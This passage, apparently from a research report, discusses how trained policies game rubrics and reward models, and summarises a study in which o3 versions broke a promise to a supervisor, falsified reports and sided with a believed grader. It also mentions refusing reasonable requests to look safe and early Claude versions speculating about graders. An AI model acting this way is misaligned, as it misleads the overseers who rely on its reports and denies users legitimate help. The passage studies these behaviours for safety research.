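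The opposing argument is that a stated criterion gives a policy a definite target. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat a rubric's key words, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety, without doing what the words require. A policy can also satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, such as by refusing reasonable requests in order to look safe. People who rate answers overall don't use a fixed list that a policy could target, and they can object to a new trick the first time they see it.

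That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a policy can exploit a criterion without reading it. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies saw only the prompts during training, but they found the gaps in the rubrics by trial and error. Policies can find a reward model's unstated preferences the same way. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, for example, a policy learned to write persuasive wrong answers when trained with a reward model that had no written criteria.

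Replacing human raters with a reward model also removes most of their ability to object to new tricks. A pharmacist who starts seeing false reassurances about meals can mark them down the same day. A reward model trained on last month's choices will keep rewarding those reassurances until the developer collects new comparisons and retrains it. Rubrics go out of date too, but the developer can fix one by adding a line.

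Keeping the criteria secret matters more when someone deliberately targets them. A company that wants a high HealthBench score can read the published rubrics and write training material to match. A model that has been exposed to the rubrics could similarly fit its answers to them if it had learned to pursue a high score.

### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. This is hard to detect from ordinary behavior because a model that serves the developer and a model that serves the grader behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

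The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented memos, articles and other documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy got documents that stated the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool before doing a coding task that they could complete only by using it. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

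| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version could be honest, but its honesty depended largely on what it inferred the grader wanted. In a test of whether the model would falsify reports, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

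Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so a greater general tendency to act on the documents doesn't fully explain the shift. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

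Models that had learned to cheat on tests also responded more strongly to the grader. For one coding choice, changing the beliefs of an ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat. The shifts were smaller for Kimi K2.5, at 2 points for the ordinary model and 15 for the version trained to cheat.

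These experiments used an automatic code grader, so they don't show whether rubrics or overall human verdicts make models more eager to please. A model can probably form exact beliefs more easily about a fixed list of criteria, but it could also act on a belief such as "raters like confident answers that agree with them." Keeping the criteria secret may not stop a model from guessing them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

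This complicates the argument that developers can safely repair a rubric once they have found its faults. Suppose a developer adds a heavy penalty for false reassurance and the policy stops telling people that a meal makes ibuprofen safe. The policy may have learned to avoid misleading patients, or only that this grader checks for false reassurance. Its answers will look the same in both cases as long as it predicts that the grader will check them.
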